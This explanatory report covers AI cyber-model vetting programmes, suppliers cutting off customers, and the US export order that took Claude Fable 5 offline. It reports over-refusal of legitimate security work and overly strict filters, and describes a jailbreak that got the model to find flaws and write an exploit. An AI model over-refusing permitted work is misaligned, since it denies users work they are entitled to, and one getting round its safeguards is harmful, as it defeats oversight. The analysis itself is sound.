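In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, which even Red customers need separate approval to use. It found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because someone outside OpenAI judged the severity. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), said that several generations of leading models had already helped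 to harden the browser. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) adds that the model wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. The kernel project cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,270 per exploit, which many criminal groups could presumably afford if they had the model.

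### Who may apply and what they get

In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three levels and opened Mythos-class models to applicants. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's Daybreak pages, as of around the start of December.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
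| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Identity or business registration, type of work, account security | Malware analysis, response to attacks, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The above, plus proof of testing work, staff background checks and control of devices | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
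| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The above, plus authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Identity or business details, intended use; hardware security keys for individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models |
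| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | A separate review of eligibility | Fewer refusals on Astra; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |

The insurer's security team would probably get Defense Access, which would cover confirming the flaw in the claims website. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. The insurer would need Red Team Access to have staff attack the company's own systems as a criminal would. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.

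These checks establish more than a passport and a selfie do. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public register. A shell company like the one Anthropic linked to MiniMax would need time and qualified staff to meet these conditions, although a patient government could supply both. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have the required account security measures, which is weaker than an inspection.

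An attacker may find it easier to steal an approved customer's credentials than to pass the review, so both companies tightly control how customers log in. Anthropic bars ordinary API keys in its two upper tiers and will do the same for Defense Access from 15 December 2026. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses it has approved in advance.

### Bypasses and false alarms

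A "universal jailbreak" is a method that reliably gets around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Outside testers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one that worked on Fable 5 and found none, according to the news site VKTR. Anthropic acknowledged that completely preventing such jailbreaks is likely impossible. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, far less time than the public will spend on a popular model. Narrower methods that work only on particular requests may also still exist. OpenAI says that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and outside tests.

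This protection also causes false alarms for honest users. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure doesn't distinguish users who meant harm from those who didn't. If the classifiers intervened in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 were malicious, at least 39 of every 40 affected sessions would be innocent. The innocent share would be even higher among security professionals, whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms substantially, which suggests that the original settings were too strict.

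Approval reduces refusals of legitimate work but does not end them. Anthropic warns members of its programme that the filters may still block work their tier allows. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was available only to vetted users, failed to complete over 40% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and researchers complained of persistent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, so switching to another provider might not have helped much.

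### The dispute over who gets in

Vetting gives AI companies influence over competition in the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage, which once came from talent, data and infrastructure, now also depends on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, had access to Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic didn't open applications for Mythos-class models to security teams generally until six months later.

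A security firm's approval for internal work doesn't cover work for clients. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service or product, and it isn't yet accepting products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from passing on their access and directs those who want to build products to a partner programme. These limits make sense, since a firm that resold open access would let unvetted customers use the models. They also favour companies with enough staff to handle the applications.

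Independent researchers can get less access, because neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tiers. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The size of that disadvantage depends on how far open-weight models lag behind, so the results for one of them, Kimi K3, on AISI's 32-step network are relevant here too. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, the restrictions give defenders a head start of months, and defenders still waiting for approval lose part of it.

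For foreign governments and companies, access to the most sensitive tier also depends on the US government. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access with US officials, and US approval had already determined who regained access to Mythos 5 after the June 2026 shutdown. Anthropic also considers whether an applicant's legal environment could force it to hand over access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. A foreign grid operator may therefore be turned away for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Project Glasswing did include organisations outside the United States, and Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more.

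Anthropic's main way of helping those without access to Mythos is to give them its results. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a warning or a suggested repair. Customers can't ask the model for anything else, so they have much less opportunity to misuse it. This would suit a hospital that wants its software fixed, but not a researcher who needs to investigate an unfamiliar flaw step by step. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

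OpenAI offers subsidised access to critical infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, and it searches open-source code for flaws at its own expense. It has also announced a $1 billion initiative to support defenders of infrastructure such as power and water systems. OpenAI states that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak.

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can keep using its public models and reapply after seven days. An error can be harder to correct at OpenAI. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a thread on the company's forum, a user described losing Blue access because of a fault that OpenAI had confirmed, then failing the new check that OpenAI asked for. Support staff said they couldn't change the result, as with OpenAI's ordinary identity checks.

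## Suppliers that cut off customers: OpenAI and Cursor, Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, because SpaceX had bought Cursor. OpenAI was using a right in its contract, not following a government order, and it dropped the plan in December before cutting anything off. Microsoft did cut off a customer in September 2025, when it disabled cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

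### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor lets programmers choose between models from several developers. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* credits this choice for Cursor's early popularity. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. It had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, so it also made Grok, a rival to OpenAI's models. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and said it would not supply any future models before then, including GPT-6 Astra.

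OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI cut off Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI cited two earlier breaches by companies that SpaceX now owns. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and xAI had, by Musk's own admission, trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI's custom contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, so it did not have to show that Cursor had done anything wrong, and it had only praise for Cursor's team.

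OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, argues that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". Competition with Codex doesn't fully explain the timing, because OpenAI was already selling Codex while it supplied Cursor. But Cursor's change of owner gave OpenAI a new worry and a contractual way to end the supply. If OpenAI feared that a rival would copy its models, it had a competitive motive as well as a legal complaint.

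Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who had become a SpaceX executive, said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the companies were in talks. The 5% figure came from one side of a negotiation, and it doesn't measure how many developers would have left Cursor over losing the models.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. By the time the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, SpaceX had renamed the program Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had meant to withhold.

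OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs but gave no details. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes that the companies did not disclose the financial terms either. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether SpaceX made a concession that answered OpenAI's objection. TechCrunch, which Clubic cites, guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic. Nobody has confirmed either guess. If the second is right, OpenAI was threatening to cut off a company it might soon need as a supplier.

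### What Cursor could have used instead

Cursor already offered other developers' models, so a programmer who lost access to OpenAI's could have switched to another. It also had its own model, Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July and included in every Cursor plan. The Next Web therefore expected, in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), that the cut-off would hurt Cursor less than it would have in June. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX had announced in June that the two companies had been training a model jointly for months, but it didn't specify whether they had started from another developer's published weights. If they had, the licence on those weights would still have bound Cursor, even though the model didn't depend on OpenAI.

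Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor. OpenAI published instructions for connecting Cursor to a personal API account, installing Codex as an extension, or buying the models through a cloud company such as Microsoft or AWS. A personal key would have worked for chat and for agents running on the programmer's own computer, but not for autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents or Cursor's command-line tool, because Cursor supplies the models for those features.

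With these workarounds, the cut-off would have protected OpenAI only weakly against SpaceX. Requests would still have started in software that SpaceX owned, and the answers would have come back to it. OpenAI would have gained a direct contract with each programmer and the ability to close a single account, neither of which it had when Cursor bought access for everyone.

Windsurf, another AI code editor, had much less time to prepare. In June 2025, when the industry expected OpenAI to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of the company's direct access to Claude. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. A month later, Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology but did not buy the company, so MindStudio, a software vendor, is wrong to say the restriction followed an acquisition by Google. Anthropic acted on the prospect of a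 sale to a competitor, whereas OpenAI waited until SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor.

### Microsoft and the recordings in the Netherlands

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian had investigated jointly with +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations and said that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

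In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft president Brad Smith told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. He presented this as an ordinary business decision, saying that Microsoft was not a government and, like every company, decided what to offer its customers. Microsoft didn't name the unit, but press reports focused on Unit 8200, which handles electronic surveillance for the Israeli military.

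Microsoft disabled only "specified" subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, according to Smith, who is quoted in Crouse (2025), *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. A large cloud customer usually divides its work into many subscriptions, each with its own bill and users, so the cloud company can close one and leave the others running. The ministry used Azure for much more than storing phone calls. The Associated Press had reported that the ministry also used it to translate communications and to support AI systems tied to airstrikes, according to SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit*.

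Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content during the inquiry, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Microsoft Cuts Off Some Azure and AI Services to Israeli Defense Unit*. Al Jazeera's *Why has Microsoft cut Israel off from some of its services?* reports that the reviewers instead used Microsoft's own communications and financial records. To bill customers, a cloud company has to record how much storage they use, in which region, and which other services they run. Microsoft could tell from such records that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands along with AI services, the evidence Smith described in Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*.

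Microsoft cannot tell from a customer's storage bill whether a file contains a phone call, so Smith claimed only that the evidence supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. The journalists had also told Microsoft what to look for. A customer that attracts no press attention and whose staff reveal little in emails to Microsoft could break the same terms for years.

The Guardian also reported, citing intelligence sources, that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to put them on Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. If the report is accurate, the recordings were already gone when Microsoft disabled the storage, 50 days after the first article. Microsoft could still deny the unit its AI services, but the unit would have kept the data it needed to start again elsewhere.

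### What a customer has to move

If the insurer lost its API provider, it would have to change its prompts, tests and tool formats. A tool is a function in the insurer's own software that the model can call, such as looking up a policy. Each provider sets its own format for describing tools to the model and for the model's calls to them. Engineers can usually translate one format into another quickly, but the system won't work until they do. *Cursor is sending Response API requests to Chat Completion API*, a November 2025 thread on Cursor's forum, describes how personal keys failed with some newer OpenAI models because Cursor was still sending requests in an older format.

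Prompts are harder to move because staff have adjusted their wording to suit one model. To find out whether a new model works as well, the insurer has to test it on old claims whose correct decisions are known. Suppose the current model gets 95% of claims right. If the insurer tested each model on a separate sample, it would need about 2,200 claims per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 93% at the usual 5% significance level. The few thousand claims it saved for fine-tuning might be enough, but it can't use the same claims to both train and test the new model.

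Customers face some of this work even when they stay with the same provider. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 in its API on 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), most code needs only a new model name, but the recommended replacements reject some old settings, and one supports tools only through a newer API format. OpenAI also scheduled two features for storing prompts and running tests to end on 30 November, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A customer that keeps its prompts and tests on its own computers is better prepared if a supplier retires a product or refuses service. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), gives programmers similar advice.

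Leaving a cloud company takes more work. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what an essential service may have to do: rewrite its applications for another interface, transfer its data, replace its identity and monitoring systems, rebuild its fine-tuned models and retrain its staff. The identity system records which employees and programs may open which files. An insurer that moved medical records without rebuilding these permissions correctly would lock out its claims staff or expose the records to people who shouldn't see them. The monitoring system warns engineers when something fails, so they need a new one before they can safely switch off the old service.

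*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) adds workflows and security procedures to the list of things that make it hard to leave a supplier. Both papers review other research, and neither measures how long a move takes. Copying the data is often quicker than the rest of the move. A connection that carries 100 gigabits a second can in principle transfer a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) in about 22 hours. It is therefore credible that the Israeli unit emptied its storage within days, but the transfer speed doesn't show when the unit could analyse the recordings again.

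The cases show more about how much warning customers got than about how long they needed to switch. Cursor had 76 days between the notice and the proposed cut-off and probably needed few of them, since its users could already choose other models. Windsurf had less than five days, which is hardly enough to test a replacement for a model that many users had chosen deliberately. Microsoft announced no notice period for the Israeli unit, but the newspaper article and the public review gave it seven weeks' warning. A company without good tests might need weeks to change APIs, and one that has built most of its systems on one cloud would plausibly need many months to leave it.

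### What the contracts allow

OpenAI relied on a change-of-control clause, which covers who owns the customer, while Microsoft relied on acceptable-use terms, which cover what the customer does. AI developers also use competitor clauses, which forbid customers to train rival models on the outputs, and OpenAI remarked that xAI's terms were similar to its own. The type of clause affects how much the supplier has to prove and how much notice the customer gets. A change of owner is public, and OpenAI's contract with Cursor set a maximum notice period. Misuse is harder to prove, but suppliers commonly reserve the right to suspend a customer as soon as they find it.

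A customer can sue if its supplier ends the service without a contractual ground or without the promised notice. Cursor would have had a weak case if OpenAI used its cancellation right as described, because the contract let OpenAI cancel whether or not its suspicions were fair. The programmers who paid Cursor were in a worse position, because they depended on a contract they had not signed and could not read.

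European law gives customers little help when a supplier cuts them off. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch. The Next Web points out that these rules don't protect customers whose supplier drops them. It is also unsettled whether a model API counts as a cloud service under the rules.

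Marciniak calls such contractual power "private governance" and considers it most dangerous when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, the decision is opaque and nobody can effectively review it. OpenAI's decision about Cursor only partly fits this description, since OpenAI published its reasons and Cursor had substitutes for OpenAI. But no independent body reviewed the decision, and OpenAI changed it after negotiating with a company that had just paid $60 billion for Cursor.

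The insurer couldn't expect the same treatment. Before signing, it could ask for a longer notice period. It could also keep a second provider tested and ready, which would take some engineering time whenever either provider retired a model.

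## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft decided which customers to refuse, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department decided for Anthropic. It required a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the public could not use Fable again for nearly three weeks.

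### From launch to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. The requirement applied until further notice, even to Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for breaking it. Anthropic had disabled both models by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Its other models kept running.

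Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 when the users were organisations named in an annex to his letter. The annex listed over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The more dangerous version came back first, probably because officials could name everyone who would get it.

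Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform as quickly as possible.

### Why Americans lost the model too

For export purposes, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. The order also covered foreign persons inside the United States, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking traffic from abroad. The sign-up form doesn't ask for citizenship, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

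Suppose the insurer's claims software had used Fable 5 that week. Dozens of employees read the software's answers, but it connects to the model with a single key. Anthropic could not have checked the employees' citizenship, which is recorded in the insurer's personnel files. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have asked business customers to certify that only Americans would use the model, but the order took effect immediately. The 26 June exemption avoided this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

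Customers who bought Claude from cloud companies lost Fable too, even though AWS and Microsoft run other developers' models on their own systems, which the developers can't access. Lutnick addressed his letter only to Anthropic, but he attached the licence requirement to the models. A French bank that used Fable through AWS was still a foreign person using Anthropic's model, so Anthropic would have risked penalties by letting the sale continue. The cloud companies presumably had to switch off their copies themselves.

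Customers therefore couldn't get around the order by buying the same model from another seller, but they could switch to a different model. The insurer could have moved its claims to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that same evening, though it would have had to do the testing described in the previous section. A security team that relied on Mythos 5 probably had no equal substitute, judging by the UK government's tests of the model's predecessor.

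Users outside the US had no influence over these events. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that access to leading models is now a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve, since few could afford to train a comparable model themselves.

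### What Amazon found

Both sides agree that the order followed a report that Fable had been jailbroken. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* says the US government attributed the discovery to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

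*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused and put its consumer product ahead of safety, so the government used export law as a last resort. Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable down voluntarily.

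Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

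On 30 June Anthropic gave a more detailed account that was slightly less favourable to itself. It had not mentioned in its first statement that Amazon's researchers also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

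This is good evidence that what Fable produced for Amazon was not dangerous in itself, although Anthropic ran the tests and had a lot to gain from the result. It doesn't show what else the method could have made Fable produce, because Fable is the full Mythos model with filters. Anthropic says the bypass opened only one borderline kind of request, which the filters blocked as a precaution, and exposed nothing specific to Mythos. The government has not published evidence to the contrary. A security researcher who reviewed the findings, quoted by the R Street Institute, said that Amazon's team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

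The order may have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

The two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about the order. Hoefer distinguishes two tests for controlling a model. Under an incremental-risk test, what matters is whether the model lets an adversary do more than it already could with other tools. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, whatever other models can do. Anthropic's defence relies on the incremental-risk test, which is supported by the argument that restricting one of several equivalent models hurts its maker and denies an adversary almost nothing. Hoefer's argument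 for the capability test is that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that the ability is new may mean acting too late. The capability test is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But if Haiku could write the same exploit, Commerce would have had to restrict Haiku too in order to apply the capability test consistently, and it restricted none of Anthropic's other models.

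That selectiveness led some observers to suspect a grudge. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But the government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later makes the theory less convincing, since officials had the same worry about OpenAI and no such quarrel with it.

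### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS, the bureau that runs US export controls, can privately inform a company by letter that a particular kind of transaction now requires a licence, even if the general rules require none. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. The letter to Anthropic was broader because it covered every foreigner in the world.

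Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, or serve their purposes. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a statute that provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

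Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it knew of no precedent for citing that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The rule is about Chinese and Russian spies, yet the order also stopped people such as Canadian programmers from using Fable.

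The order applied to foreigners in the United States through the deemed-export rule. This rule applies when someone "releases" technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person in the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. Because of this rule, Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access.

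All of this applies only if Anthropic exports something when Claude answers a prompt. Neither legal ground establishes that.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things Commerce might have meant to control: the model's weights, particular outputs, and any use of the running model.

The weights are the easiest thing to fit into export law, because they are a file that someone can send abroad. Under the previous administration, the Commerce Department briefly had a rule on exporting them. But Fable's weights never leave the servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect almost no customers, but it would affect foreign employees who handle the weights, possibly including people Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

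Fable's outputs do reach users abroad, and the EAR control some software for breaking into computers. If Fable explained to a user in Moscow how to build such software, the explanation itself could count as technology under the EAR, and Anthropic would clearly have sent it to a foreigner. This is probably the government's best argument that at least some answers are exports.

However, it is a poor justification for the order Lutnick gave. His letter named the two models, not a category of answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. An answer about an insurance claim, for example, isn't information for making cyber weapons. To justify banning all use because of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the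 jailbreak.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to call use of the model alone a release of technology. A user types a question and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything.

BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website in June 2026, it said that using software over a network is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years to serve foreign customers. A hosted model seems to fit this description well, because Anthropic runs the software and the customer gets the results. The House of Representatives apparently saw a gap in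 the law too, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access.

The government's strongest reply is that a model can be distilled, meaning that another model can be trained on its answers. Anthropic complained about such copying in February, so it can hardly argue that its model's answers reveal nothing about the model. The government could argue that the cloud opinions dealt with software that could not leak through ordinary use, and that BIS should not have to apply them to software that can.

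The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute programs. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, so giving a foreigner in the United States a copy of a program is not a deemed export. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, an answer from Claude shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

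The analogy is persuasive for foreigners inside the United States but weaker for those abroad. The exception for object code is part of the deemed-export rule, and sending a program out of the country can still be an export. For users abroad, Anthropic has to rely on the cloud opinions and on the simpler argument that it sends them answers and keeps the program. Distillation takes thousands or millions of answers, so it might justify restricting bulk access by AI labs, but it hardly makes one reply to one person a transfer of the model.

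The Harvard essay mentions another possible defence, an exception in the EAR for software that its maker has widely disseminated. That defence is hard to combine with the rest of Anthropic's case, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it.

Commerce therefore had reasonable grounds to control the weights and perhaps some answers about hacking, but its authority to control all use of Fable was doubtful. Other laws were not clearly better suited. The Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could add a temporary entry with technical thresholds to its list of controlled items. Developers would then at least know which models concerned the government.

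### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company argued that the order exceeded the export control statute and that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models.

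Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether answering a prompt is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). A short order is hard to challenge because the main harm to the customer ends when the government lifts the order, usually long before a judge can rule.

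Four House members from both parties had written to Lutnick on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) contains twelve questions. The members asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They also asked whether officials had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, and whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency consultation process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. They requested answers by 26 June, which was also the day Lutnick restored access for the first organisations.

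### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had pledged to address security risks in the models and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic has reported this assessment. If it applied to the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to take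 the model offline.

Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests. Most of these commitments extended cooperation that had begun before the order.

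Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two measures. Both sides could have used the scale to argue more precisely in June, but it would not have required Commerce to wait for a certain score before acting.

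### OpenAI's approved partners

OpenAI received no such letter, but it also let the government influence who could use a new model. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had limited the release at the government's request and that the administration had approved the partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a broader release within weeks, and said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

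OpenAI could have legally refused, because it had received a request rather than an order. But it had just seen Commerce shut down the best models of its competitor Anthropic, reportedly after Anthropic refused to withdraw one of them voluntarily. In both cases, a company that was not on the list could not use the model and had no published criteria to meet or procedure for appealing.

### The rules that now apply

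The government reviews new models through a voluntary process based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. President Trump issued it on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

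The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The R Street Institute therefore called the June letter the regime that the president had disclaimed. The letter is hard to reconcile with the order as policy, but the legal contradiction is smaller because the clause limits only what that section authorises and leaves Commerce's existing export powers intact.

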